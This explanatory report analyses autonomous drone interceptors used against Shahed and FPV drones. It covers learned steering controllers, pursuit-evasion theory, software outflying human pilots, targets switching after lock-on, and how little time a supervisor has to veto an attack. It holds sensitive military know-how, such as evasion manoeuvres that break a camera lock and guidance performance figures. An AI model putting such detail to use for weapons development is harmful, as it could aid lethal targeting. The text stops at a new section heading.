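Zhang and colleagues get around this by using more of the image. Their software fits a three-dimensional box around the target, which gives its proportions and tilt as well as its direction. A multicopter has to tilt to accelerate sideways, so the software can infer its acceleration from its tilt. It can combine this with the changing view to estimate distance and size, even from a stationary camera if the target is manoeuvring. They tested the method in simulation and in real-world experiments. But the method depends on seeing the target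 clearly enough to judge its tilt, which is difficult when a distant drone is only a few pixels wide.

An interceptor can also steer without knowing the distance to its target. The ISB-NMPC quadcopter received no information about its target's position or speed. In one flight it reached 17 m/s while approaching a nearly stationary target, and in another it pursued a target that a second drone towed along a wavy path at about 5 m/s.

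### Learning to intercept from direction alone

Researchers can let a neural network learn to steer by trial and error instead of programming a steering rule. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (Anoruo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a quadcopter in simulation. The network receives the direction to the target and the interceptor's own velocity and orientation, but not the distance to the target. A form of memory lets it infer the target's movement from how the direction changes over time. The training still used the old principle, rewarding the network for closing in while keeping the bearing constant.

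The simulated targets flew at constant speeds of up to 10 m/s along ellipses, spirals and figures of eight. The network was trained only on ellipses, so the other two shapes tested it on unfamiliar paths. A run counted as a success if the interceptor came within 0.3 metres of the target in twelve seconds. Over 110,000 test runs, the best version caught about 60% of targets at speeds of up to 8 m/s. A version trained in a simpler simulation, which treated the quadcopter as a moving point, caught about 30%. It probably did worse because a real quadcopter must tilt before it can change course, which the simpler simulation left out.

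It is hard to predict outdoor performance from the 60% figure. The strict 0.3-metre radius and demanding paths made the test harder, but the simulated interceptor had cameras facing in every direction, the target never left its view, and the detector never made a mistake. Anoruo and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations, along with the target's constant speed and the lack of tests on a real aircraft.

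### Learning to intercept with a real aircraft

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, took a learned controller into the air. Their work at TU Delft in the Netherlands used two model aeroplanes of the same type, with wings 1.7 metres across, one as the interceptor and one as the target. The neural network operates the throttle and control surfaces directly, using a filtered estimate of the target's position. That estimate includes distance, which the software calculates by assuming a 1.7-metre wingspan. Dremian BV, a company that paid for part of the study, supplied the detection software.

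In simulation, the learned controller outperformed the older rules in most conditions. It caught 78% of strongly accelerating targets, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. But against a steady target at 20 m/s, the fastest speed in the comparison, pure pursuit caught 92% and the learned controller only 70%. That speed was partly outside the network's training. Pure pursuit also chases the target from behind, which is usually a weakness but helps here because the low closing speed leaves more time for small corrections.

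Despite the geometry above, proportional navigation did worse than pure pursuit against accelerating targets, largely because of the camera. The simulated camera pointed forward with a 60-degree field of view, so it covered only 30 degrees to either side. An aeroplane flying 39 degrees ahead of its target would not have the target in the picture, whereas pure pursuit keeps the target near the centre. When the researchers gave all the controllers an ideal camera with a 180-degree view, proportional navigation improved so much that in the hardest tests it slightly outperformed the learned controller with the ordinary camera.

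The direction of approach made an even larger difference. The learned controller caught 83% of targets when chasing them from behind but 58% when meeting them head-on, where pure pursuit caught 34%. The lower head-on rates are discouraging for defence against jet-powered drones, because slower interceptors can reach them only from ahead.

In the first real flights, the team tested the steering without relying on the detector by feeding the interceptor the coordinates of virtual targets. The aircraft passed through a stationary target in five of six attempts. Against a target moving at 8 m/s, it succeeded in four of eight, once passing within 0.3 metres. Two of the failures were near misses, and in the other two the interceptor steered away from the target, probably because of a bad distance estimate.

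The final test was against the second aeroplane, which flew at about 15 m/s while its pilot made evasive movements. A person aimed the interceptor at it and switched on the network after seeing a detection on the camera feed. Three of six attempts succeeded, meaning that the two aircraft came so close that their pilots took over to prevent a collision. Estimates from video put the closest approaches at about 3, 6 and 8 metres, although in two cases the aircraft probably came closer than the measured frame shows. All three attempts would therefore probably, though not certainly, have ended within the 3-metre radius that the team used elsewhere. Six attempts are too few to establish a success rate, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

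### From test speeds to combat speeds

| Test | Interceptor | Target speed | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anoruo and colleagues | Simulated quadcopter | Up to 8 m/s (29 km/h) | About 60% | Within 0.3 m |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, virtual target | Real aeroplane | 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 4 of 8 | Within 3 m |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, real target | Real aeroplane | About 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 3 of 6 | Pilots took over to avoid a collision |

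The drones that interceptors chase in Ukraine are several times faster. Propeller-driven Shaheds cruise at roughly 185 to 200 km/h (51 to 56 m/s), according to Defence Blog. Jet-powered versions cruise at 300 to 350 km/h and can reach 500 to 600 km/h in bursts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Shaheds cost $10,000 each*.

Steering is harder at higher speeds, even if the interceptor speeds up by the same factor as its target, because the radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed. At the same sideways acceleration, a LITAVR flying at 97 m/s needs a turn almost six times as wide as the Delft aeroplane did at its top speed of about 40 m/s. It must therefore correct its course earlier, when the target is still small in the picture and the detector is less reliable.

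Other things are easier in combat. Most Shaheds follow a programmed route, whereas the Delft target had a pilot trying to avoid the interceptor. Shaheds are also larger than a model aeroplane, so they are easier to detect. There is direct evidence that automatic guidance can work at these speeds. Ukraine's ZIRKA interceptor has a top speed of 340 km/h, and *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) reports that an upgraded version destroyed a jet-powered drone. With its guidance software, the crew mostly had to manage the closing speed.

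A single kill shows that interception at this speed is possible, but the number of failed attempts hasn't been reported. The makers of combat interceptors publish their successes. The two university groups also published their failures, but their tests were at a fraction of the speed. Nobody has published how often terminal guidance hits a Shahed after lock-on. An interceptor's overall success rate doesn't measure this, because it includes launches that never found a target.

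### Losing the target, or following the wrong one

Often the camera finds nothing to lock on to. The squadron commander told Defence Blog that even interceptors with guidance systems are not guaranteed to find a Shahed in rain, fog or cloud, and that nearly all Shaheds can get through in such weather. The LITAVR's operator can switch between a daylight and a thermal camera, according to Kyiv Post, and can bring the drone back if no target appears. When an interceptor fails in this way, the defenders miss an interception, but the failure puts nobody else in danger.

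If an interceptor loses its target after lock-on, its software does not necessarily stop. In the Delft flights, the detector sometimes found nothing for seconds at a time, and the interceptor continued on the filter's prediction. In one successful attempt, it lost its target for at least 1.7 seconds and then found it again. The researchers count this as a strength, and it does help the interceptor hit its target, but the prediction gets worse with time. The longest gap the team describes is 3.7 seconds. In that time, a LITAVR at full speed would gain more than 150 metres on an ordinary Shahed, and something else could enter the camera's view.

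That 3.7-second gap came from the first attempt against the real aeroplane, which went wrong before the network took control. The detector had marked a bird or another aircraft, and the people on the ground took it for their target. Once they switched on the network, the interceptor chased the object normally. The filter's distance estimate shrank steadily, as it would in a correct interception, so it gave no sign of the mistake. van Hamersveld and colleagues state that their controller cannot distinguish a real target from anything else that produces detections. Its training had included gaps and noise but never a false target. The filter also discarded the detector's confidence scores, so the network could not respond differently to a doubtful detection.

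The object being tracked can also change during the flight. In the attempt with the 1.7-second gap, the distance estimate started at 12 metres, jumped to 54 and then fell to 4. The researchers suspect that the detector briefly locked on to other things before it found the aeroplane again. Palumbo and colleagues describe a related problem in missiles, whose radar may be unable to separate two targets flying close together until very late in the approach. Shaheds often fly in groups with decoys, so an interceptor's camera could easily have two similar shapes in view.

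The operator approves an attack on a particular object, but the software steers towards a series of detections. Usually they all come from that object. If they begin to come from another one, the interceptor will attack something that nobody chose, and the record will still show an approval. This does no harm if the software switches from one Shahed to another, but it does if the new target is a friendly interceptor chasing the same Shahed. To prevent that, the operator would have to notice the change on a small video picture.

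This risk depends on where in the flight the software takes over. The Mangust, a jet-powered Ukrainian interceptor, can see targets at 800 metres but starts guiding itself only at 150 to 200 metres, according to Militarnyi's *KB Tekhnari Presents Jet-Powered Interceptor for Shahed Drones*. It then needs no input from the operator, but over such a short distance there is little opportunity for the lock to move to something else. The operator of MaXon's interceptor approves a radar track, so the first object the camera finds may already be the wrong one.

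In the tests with virtual targets, the Delft interceptor flew past its target and immediately turned sharply to get it back into view. Nobody had designed it to attack again, but its training runs had always ended at interception, so it had never learned to stop. Yartura's Dancer interceptor is meant to attack again after a miss. An interceptor may lose sight of its target during the turn, and its software must then pick out an object again. If several drones are nearby, the original approval does not specify which one it may attack.

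A designer could let the approval expire after a miss or after a set time without a detection, and require the operator to confirm the target again. That would need a working radio link and a few spare seconds, and an interceptor near its target may have neither. The P1-SUN pilot's second order partly solves the problem, because it lets the pilot catch any change of target earlier in the pursuit, but not one that happens after the pilot presses the button.

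## What happens when the target fights back, and can software outfly people?

A Shahed on a programmed route does not react to the interceptor behind it. When a target does react, each drone's best turn depends on what the other does next. Mathematicians call this a pursuit-evasion game. They solved simple versions on paper decades ago, and research groups have recently trained neural networks to play it with real quadcopters. Other groups have tested software against human pilots in races and mock dogfights.

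### The homicidal chauffeur

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs described the best-known pursuit-evasion game in a 1951 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless, empty car park. The car is faster but can't turn tightly, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. RAND was interested in military versions of the problem, such as a fighter jet trying to evade a faster but less agile missile, according to *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*, an article in the newsletter The Magnet.

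The driver wants the chase to be as short as possible, and the pedestrian wants it as long as possible. Solving the game means finding a rule for each player that gives the best move from every position, so that neither could do better by changing only their own rule. Isaacs found such rules by working backwards from the moment of capture.

If the pedestrian simply runs away, the car catches up. It is better to step aside as the car arrives. A car that cannot turn sharply enough to follow will drive past and have to come round again. Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, worked out the game for a much wider range of speeds and turning abilities than Isaacs had, and compared this move to a bullfighter's sidestep. The pedestrian can repeat it for ever if

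r / R < g × arcsin g + √(1 − g²) − 1.

r is the capture radius (how close the car must come for a hit), R is the radius of the car's tightest turn, and g is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. The angle is in radians. The pedestrian must also start outside a small danger zone directly in front of the car.

For a pedestrian moving at half the car's speed, the right-hand side is about 0.13, so the pedestrian can escape if the car has to come within 13% of its turning radius to catch them. The threshold is 34% at four-fifths of the car's speed and 2% at one-fifth.

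Suppose an interceptor flies at 97 m/s, like the LITAVR, and can accelerate sideways at 30 m/s², about three times gravity. Its tightest turn then has a radius of roughly 310 metres. By Merz's formula, a perfectly agile target flying at half that speed could dodge it indefinitely unless the interceptor could hit it from 40 metres away. An interceptor that rams its target has to get much closer than that.

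A faster interceptor would hardly help. If its speed doubled and its sideways acceleration stayed the same, the target would be relatively slower, but the interceptor's turning circle would be four times as wide. The two effects almost cancel out. For a target flying at speed u and an interceptor with sideways acceleration a, the critical distance is approximately

u² / (2a),

which does not include the interceptor's speed at all. Speed decides whether an interceptor can catch up with a target that flies straight, as most Shaheds do. Against a target that dodges, the ability to turn matters more.

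Dodging helps a real drone less than these figures suggest. Merz lists the game's unrealistic assumptions, including constant speeds, motion on a flat plane and instant responses. A real interceptor can slow down before a turn, and no aircraft can change direction instantly. A quadcopter comes much closer than a winged drone like the Shahed, which needs a wide turn of its own. In the game, each player also knows exactly where the other is. A real drone whose only camera points forward can't see an interceptor coming from behind, so it wouldn't know when to dodge.

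When the condition for escape is not met, the driver can always win but may first have to drive away. A pedestrian beside or behind the car can stay inside its turning circle, where the car can't reach them. In Isaacs's solution, as The Magnet recounts it, the driver turns away to gain room and then swings back. The pedestrian runs after the car for as long as possible, then turns and flees. Pure pursuit would never make the driver turn away, because it always points the pursuer at its target.

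Isaacs's players also know each other's top speed. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption. Its pedestrian can move at two speeds, and the driver has to estimate the higher one from what the pedestrian has done so far. If the driver only has to turn towards the pedestrian and then chase in a straight line, the pedestrian holds off capture longest by moving at full speed throughout. From some other starting positions, the pedestrian held off capture for longer by starting slowly and speeding up later, presumably because the driver had committed to a turn that suited a slower target.

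### Training two opponents against each other

Merz could describe any position in the game with two numbers giving the pedestrian's location relative to the car. Describing two quadcopters also requires their speeds, tilts and rotations, in three dimensions. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact method works poorly with so many variables.

Competitive training uses practice instead of calculating an exact solution. In a simulator, one neural network flies the pursuer and another flies the evader. A training program rewards the first for catching its opponent and the second for avoiding capture, and adjusts both networks according to the results. As one improves, the other faces a harder opponent. By contrast, the network that Anoruo and colleagues trained had practised only against targets on fixed paths.

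In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a pursuer carrying a net against an equally agile evader. The advantage shifted several times during training. At first the pursuer found a quick way to catch an evader that could barely fly. The evader then learned to escape almost every time, until the pursuer found a new approach. By the end, the evader used dives, sharp turns, sudden stops and feints.

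The researchers compared the two networks with simpler methods. Two pursuers followed fixed rules, either pure pursuit or a form of proportional navigation adapted to multicopters. One evader hovered, and another followed a rule that pushed it away from the pursuer and the walls. Each pairing flew 10,000 simulated chases. The table shows how many ended in a catch within ten seconds in an arena 40 metres square.

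| Pursuer | Hovering target | Rule-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Adapted proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The learned pursuer did best against the kind of opponent it had trained with. Against the rule-based evader, it caught only half as many drones as adapted proportional navigation did. It also failed to catch four out of five stationary drones, usually because it ran out of time. Gavin and colleagues think its training probably never included a stationary target. The network also has no memory, so it cannot distinguish a drone that has been hovering all along from one that has paused briefly before darting away.

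In a much smaller arena, eight metres square, the learned pursuer caught 91% of hovering targets and beat both fixed rules against every kind of moving target. Part of its lead came from avoiding the walls, which the fixed rules ignore. A chase counted as an escape if the pursuer crashed. In the large arena, pure pursuit crashed in 73.5% of its chases against the learned evader and ran out of time in about 1%. An interceptor over open country has no walls to hit, so the comparison overstates the learned pursuer's advantage there.

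Tang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect, because their conventional pursuers had protection against leaving the arena. The pursuer had to keep the evader in view, inside a cone extending three metres in front of the pursuer. Against one group of learned evaders, three conventional steering rules did this 38%, 55% and 66% of the time. Learned pursuers did it 68 to 77% of the time with less information, since they received the evader's position only while it was in view. Learning still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than it appeared to have against the crash-prone rules.

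A network that trains only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones. Tang and colleagues measured this by saving an evader about a third of the way through training and testing later pursuers against it. In one run, the pursuer from that stage kept the saved evader in view 73% of the time, but the final pursuer did so only 54% of the time. In a second run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. The final pursuers scored 91% and 79% against the evaders they were training with, so they would have seemed at their best if judged only by those scores.

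One remedy is to keep old opponents for practice. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, KTH Stockholm, 2025) describes a method that does this and makes the most difficult opponents appear more often. Each method's score was the lower of its simulated win rates as pursuer and as evader, against networks trained by other methods. This method scored 59%, compared with 40% for a version that used all the old opponents equally often and 27% for training against only the latest opponent.

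Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training against the latest opponent gave the best average performance in both roles, despite the forgetting. This does not refute the KTH result, because their pursuers had to keep the evader in view rather than catch it, and they ran each training method only twice. But both studies found that a network's rating depended heavily on which opponents it faced. That is a problem for anyone testing an interceptor, because the enemy decides how the target flies.

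### From simulation to real flight

All three groups then flew real quadcopters indoors with networks trained only in simulation. Motion-capture systems, which track aircraft with fixed equipment around the room, supplied the positions. The interceptors therefore did not have to locate the target with their own cameras, which is one of the hardest parts of the job.

Gavin and colleagues flew a real pursuer against a simulated evader to avoid collisions. The pursuer made seven catches in 28 seconds without crashing, or one every four seconds, which is close to the average of 3.8 seconds in the matching simulation. But this was a single flight, and the simulated evader was not affected by real air or motors.

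Tang and colleagues flew both networks on real aircraft for nearly fifteen minutes in total, over ten flights. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% in simulations that began from the same positions. The match is less exact than it looks, because results varied almost three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones, and both aircraft flew more slowly than in simulation. The team had also picked this pair of networks after trying several in the air.

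Some of the evader's manoeuvres carried over to real aircraft. In one flight it dashed towards the edge of the arena, reversed and slipped behind the pursuer, much as it had in simulation. In another it swung from side to side and repeatedly left the pursuer's field of view. Such a move could break the lock of an interceptor that steers by a forward-facing camera, even if the evader were no faster. The interceptor would then have to rely only on its filter's prediction.

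The KTH study has the best flight data because it counted how often one real drone caught another. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used two quadcopters, each ten centimetres across and about 40 grams. Their best pursuer caught its target in 27 of 31 flights, including 10 of 13 against learned evaders. In two of the four failures, the pursuer left the arena. In the study's other eleven flights, an evader trained by the same method faced different pursuers and escaped eight times.

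These rates can't be compared directly with the simulated ones. A capture in real flight meant coming within 15 centimetres, rather than the 10 required in simulation, because the real drones' propeller guards could touch before their centres were 10 centimetres apart. Each real flight also began from the same standard positions.

A person flew one of the drones in six flights. The software caught the human-flown evader in all three of its attempts, after about three seconds, and escaped the human-flown pursuer in the other three flights. The contest was unfair, as the KTH group acknowledges, because the person could only command a velocity, while the networks directly controlled thrust and rotation, which allows much more agile flying.

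The chases were also slow. The fastest pursuer reached 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h, and the median closing speed at capture was 0.73 m/s, which is slower than walking. The training reduced the reward for captures at high closing speed. In the earlier example of an interceptor aiming ahead of a crossing drone, the closing speed was 62 m/s, about 85 times higher. A network meant to cause collisions would be trained with different rewards, and it might miss more often because it would have less time to respond to a late turn.

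### Evasion in the war

Higher speed is the best-documented reason Russia's attack drones have become harder to catch. Speed alone does not make a drone an evader in Isaacs's sense, because the drone flies the same way whether or not anything is chasing it. The same is true of a turn programmed before take-off, although it may ruin an interception if it happens to come in the last few seconds.

Jet-powered Shaheds have something in common with the deceptive pedestrian that Mahapatra and colleagues studied. They can fly much faster in bursts than they normally cruise, so a crew that plans an interception from the observed speed may find the target well ahead of its predicted position, even if the burst was not a response to the interceptor.

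FPV drones can actively evade an interceptor, because their pilots can react to what they see. The warning about sudden manoeuvres in the Yolka's manual suggests that dodging can work against that interceptor, which is in use, but it doesn't show how often. A pilot first has to notice the interceptor, which is difficult if it comes from behind.

### Racing against people

Drone racing is a clear measure of flying skill because people and software can fly the same course against the clock. In April 2025, a drone from TU Delft knocked three human world champions out of a tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drone worked.

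The drones had to fly two laps through eleven square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The Delft drone carried a single camera, motion sensors and its own computers. Unlike the laboratories described above, the hall had no motion-capture system. One neural network found the gates in the camera picture. A filter combined this with the motion-sensor data to estimate where the drone was, and a second, very small network converted the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The drone reached 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h.

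The best evidence that the software was faster comes from comparing times across different heats. The Delft drone finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while the fastest time listed for a human in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, a large gap for such a short race. Its head-to-head wins are weaker evidence. The results list no time for the human opponent in any of the three heats it won, probably because the pilots crashed or stopped before the finish, and no time for either side in the final. A pilot who has fallen behind in a knockout race has little to lose by taking risks, so a crash is a poor measure of how fast that pilot can fly.

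It gave up reliability for speed. The team trained several versions of the second network, and the one that won the separate time trial for software completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable version completed 88% of 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, more than three seconds slower than the fastest human's. Crashing in two flights out of seven may be acceptable in a race, or even for a cheap interceptor over empty fields, but it would be much less acceptable over a city.

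The drone also had a map of the course, and it corrected its position by comparing the gates in its camera images with their locations on the map. The team had trained the second network to fly that particular track as fast as possible. The map helps to explain how the drone once finished with half of its camera images corrupted, since it needed only an occasional good image of a gate. Losing half of its images would be a bigger problem for an interceptor, because its target would have moved in the meantime. Bahnam and colleagues add that their system relies heavily on the gates being rectangular, whereas human pilots can adapt to other shapes without training.

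The drone ran the fastest racing software in Abu Dhabi but could not detect other aircraft, which any interceptor must be able to do. This made no difference against the human pilots, but in a separate race between four autonomous drones it flew into another team's drone while trying to lap it, and came third.

### Dogfights against people

Dogfights add an opponent who reacts. The best-known contest is the AlphaDogfight trials, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in a simulator in August 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew a virtual F-16. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times in a row without taking a hit, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*.

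A 5–0 result is strong evidence that this program was better than this pilot at the simulated task. But a simulator can supply the exact position and speed of both aircraft, while a real fighter must estimate them from imperfect sensors. The human also lacked the physical sensations that pilots normally use, and neither side risked anything in a collision.

Chinese military researchers in Sichuan later staged a dogfight with real aircraft, two small fixed-wing drones. Software flew one and a person on the ground flew the other. According to Flying, the person attacked first, but the software predicted the move and stayed close behind. The person then dived, hoping the software would follow and crash. Instead, the software waited for the other aircraft to pull up, and it kept its advantage until the fight was called off after about 90 seconds.

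A pilot on the ground can't feel the aircraft accelerate and has to control it over a radio link. That would be unfair in a test of fighter pilots, but FPV pilots work under the same handicap, so the result is more relevant to small interceptors than to crewed jets. Flying describes only one fight, which is not enough to show how often the software would win. The article also doesn't explain how each aircraft knew where the other was. If they exchanged positions by radio, the software had information that no enemy would provide.

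Software has since flown full-size fighters. According to DARPA (2026), flights of the experimental X-62A jet proved that software could fly a real fighter in a dogfight. In July 2026 the agency announced that software was also flying an ordinary F-16, modified under a programme called VENOM. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between software and manual control. The announcement does not mention any dogfights in the VENOM flights or give scores against human pilots, so it shows that the software can control the aircraft, but not that it flies better than a person.

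The safety pilot also makes such flights harder to interpret. If the pilot takes over before a mistake becomes dangerous, nobody learns how the flight would have ended. DARPA calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop". It is an unusually strong form of supervision because the supervisor is inside the aircraft, can see its surroundings and can take control without a radio link. An interceptor's supervisor has none of these advantages. Despite this supervision in DARPA's flights, James Valpiani, the general who was managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

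Software can already outfly skilled people when the task is narrow and it has good information about where everything is. It will probably get better at manoeuvring, because competitive training can produce new opponents indefinitely. It is weaker at seeing the target and at handling behaviour that was missing from its training, which are the conditions an enemy can influence most.

### Choosing whom to attack

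In all of these chases and dogfights, somebody chose the opponent before the flight. The KTH pursuer received the coordinates of one other drone and had to get close to them. If the motion-capture system had tracked a bird instead, the network would have chased the bird. The Delft interceptor described in the previous section made a similar mistake outdoors.

The tests scored catches, hits, finishing times or time in view. None of them included a reason to break off, such as the discovery that the target was friendly. The human pilots did not face that decision either, so the results are no evidence that people would make it better. Because the tests did not measure judgement, a 5–0 win in a simulator is no reason to trust a program to choose targets.

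The skill that helps an interceptor catch enemy FPV drones also makes it more dangerous when it targets a friendly drone by mistake. The friendly drone's pilot might escape a clumsy interceptor by turning sharply or keeping their distance, but would have less chance against one that had practised against expert evaders.

A target that fights back also makes a second pass more likely, which is a problem because approval was given for the first. In one simulated chase described by Gavin and colleagues, the pursuer missed on its first attempt and caught the evader on its second, after 13 seconds. In a simulator with only two drones, a pursuer making a second pass cannot choose the wrong target. A useful test of judgement would add friendly drones and decoys, let the target disappear among them, and reward the software for breaking off when it could no longer identify the target.

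## How long does a supervisor have to stop an attack?

A person who is on the loop can stop an attack only if there is enough time between lock-on and impact. The starting figure is a simple division:

time to impact = distance at lock-on ÷ closing speed.

Several delays use up part of the time before impact. The video has to reach the supervisor, who must recognise the object and decide what to do. Then the command has to reach the drone, and the drone has to turn far enough to miss. If these steps take longer than the time to impact, the supervisor cannot stop the attack.

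The count starts at lock-on because nobody can know before then which object the software will follow.

### What uses up the time

Engineers call the delay between the camera lens and the viewer's screen glass-to-glass latency, according to the survey *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023). *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reports a delay of 48 milliseconds for an FPV camera and goggles. *Digital Video Transmission System Decision Matrix*, a comparison by the student team UWARG, lists 14 to 40 milliseconds for digital FPV systems and over 100 for a link that uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The delay is longer for a pilot who works from another city over satellite and internet connections.

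A sharper picture would help the supervisor recognise the target, but higher resolution adds delay at the transmitter, so the picture arrives later. Average delays can also be misleading, because a link that usually takes 50 milliseconds may occasionally freeze for a second or two, and one freeze at the wrong moment is enough to keep a veto from arriving in time. Engineers therefore often set a limit on how likely the delay is to exceed some maximum.

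In *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021), Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza tracked the eyes of 21 experienced FPV pilots in a racing simulator. The pilots' steering commands came an average of 220 milliseconds after the matching eye movements. A supervisor is unlikely to be that fast, because someone watching software fly must first notice that something is wrong. The pilots, by contrast, were already steering, knew the course, and typically looked at each gate 1.5 seconds before they reached it.

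There is little evidence about how long it takes to recognise a target and decide. One rough indication comes from a Ukrainian ground-attack drone whose video Russian forces reportedly intercepted. According to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, at 0:56 in the recording the screen showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of a target, and by 1:02 it had locked on. So the operator took about six seconds, including the time to aim.

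The supervisor's command gets back to the drone quickly. The drone in *Embodied Flight with a Drone* exchanged messages with its controller 30 times a second, so a command might wait up to 33 milliseconds for the next message. The motors of a typical small FPV drone can take 50 milliseconds or more to reach full speed, according to Oscar Liang's hobbyist guide *FPV Drone Latency Explained*.

The aircraft then takes time to move, which is the longest mechanical delay for an interceptor. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (Zhao, Allison and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers of drones steered by head movements typically overlook this delay. An interceptor accelerating sideways at 30 m/s² takes √(2 × 10 / 30), or about 0.8 seconds, to move ten metres off course. In a chase, it can slow down instead, but this hardly helps in a head-on approach because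 the target keeps coming.

The fixed delays are roughly 0.05 seconds for the video, 0.22 for the reaction, 0.03 for the command, 0.05 for the motors and 0.8 for the turn, or about 1.2 seconds in total. The supervisor has the rest of the time before impact to recognise the target and decide.

### Chases and head-on approaches

An interceptor flying at 83 m/s (300 km/h) behind an ordinary Shahed flying at 51 m/s closes the gap at 32 m/s. If it locks on from 2 km away, the supervisor has about 62 seconds to stop the attack. If the two approach head-on, their speeds add up, and the supervisor has about 15 seconds from the same distance, or less than four seconds from 500 metres.

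FPV drones are slower, but they may also lock on at much shorter range. If two of them start 150 metres apart and fly towards each other at 20 m/s each, they also collide in less than four seconds.

| Encounter | Distance at lock-on | Closing speed | Time to impact | Left for recognising and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor chases ordinary Shahed | 2 km | 32 m/s | 62.5 s | 61.3 s |
| Interceptor meets ordinary Shahed head-on | 2 km | 134 m/s | 14.9 s | 13.7 s |
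| Interceptor meets ordinary Shahed head-on | 500 m | 134 m/s | 3.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Two FPV drones meet head-on | 150 m | 40 m/s | 3.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Fast interceptor chases jet-powered drone that has slowed to 300 km/h | 500 m | 19 m/s | 25.7 s | 24.5 s |
| Fast interceptor meets jet-powered drone head-on at 400 km/h | 2 km | 214 m/s | 9.4 s | 8.2 s |
| Fast interceptor meets jet-powered drone head-on at 400 km/h | 500 m | 214 m/s | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |

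A supervisor who needs six seconds could stop the attack in four of these seven encounters. That count assumes they can recognise the target as soon as the software locks on, which may not be possible. A Shahed is about 2.5 metres wide. In a picture 1,920 pixels across that covers 60 degrees, it would be about two pixels wide at 2 km and nine at 500 metres. If the supervisor can't make out its shape until 500 metres, 11 of the 15 seconds in the longer head-on approach pass before they can start assessing it. A camera with a narrower view would show the target larger, but could lose it more easily.

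### Jet-powered targets

The fast interceptor in the table is the newest version of SkyFall's P1-SUN, which reaches 370 km/h according to Janes. A company spokesperson told Janes that jet-powered Gerans have an average top speed of about 400 km/h but can't sustain it without running out of fuel. The interceptor strikes once they slow down. This approach also gives a supervisor far more time than a head-on attack, as long as the interceptor's battery lasts.

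Ukraine is now also trying to hit these drones from the front. On 8 December 2026, the defence ministry announced that an interceptor using a new system from Perennial Autonomy had brought down a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026), the software has to detect and track the target, predict the meeting point and correct the course in the final seconds, at a speed impossible for a human operator. The report gives neither the drones' speeds nor the lock-on distance, so the time the supervisor had to stop the attack is unknown. But a person too slow to steer in those seconds is probably also too slow to notice a wrong target and cancel.

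More such engagements are likely. Brave1 has two developers working on head-on interception, and seven manufacturers are developing terminal guidance for use against targets flying faster than 400 km/h.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* describes the war against jet-powered drones as becoming "a contest over reaction time". Katola reports that faster drones can cut gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

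Jet-powered drones are only two or three times as fast as propeller-driven ones, so speed alone can't explain such a large drop. Low flight probably explains much of the rest, because crews see a low drone later. One gunner told The Kyiv Independent that his crew had five or six seconds to find, target and destroy Shaheds at lower altitudes. The time a supervisor has to stop an attack likewise depends as much on the distance at lock-on as on the target's speed.

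### Vetoes and approvals

When gunners run out of time, the drone gets away. When a supervisor with a veto runs out of time, the attack goes ahead.

Requiring approval does not necessarily give the supervisor more time. An interceptor that flies head-on at its target while waiting for approval must turn away if no answer comes, and the turn takes the same 0.8 seconds. In a chase, it can follow the target while it waits if it is fast enough to keep up.

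Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, 2% of the lock-ons are on the wrong object, and the supervisor responds in time to 90% of the attacks, always correctly. If attacks go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes them, the other 100 proceed unchecked, about two of them against the wrong object. If attacks require approval, none of those 100 goes ahead, so the defenders lose about 98 good interceptions to prevent two bad ones. Under a heavy raid, many commanders would choose the veto, but they might choose differently if one of the two wrong objects could be a crewed aircraft.

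Slow approval has already let targets escape in Ukraine. *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (sUAS News, 2026) describes the Soviet-style system the country had when the full-scale war began. Radar data went up to a command centre, a colonel considered it, and by the time the order came back down, the target had gone. In early 2022, jamming and the number of threats overwhelmed this system, and units waited for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors began collecting their own data, from radar feeds to civilian flight-tracking apps, instead of waiting for permission.

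That experience is a good reason not to send each decision up a long chain of command, but a weaker reason not to ask the pilot to confirm with a click, because the pilot already knows the situation and may need only a few seconds.

### One supervisor, several interceptors

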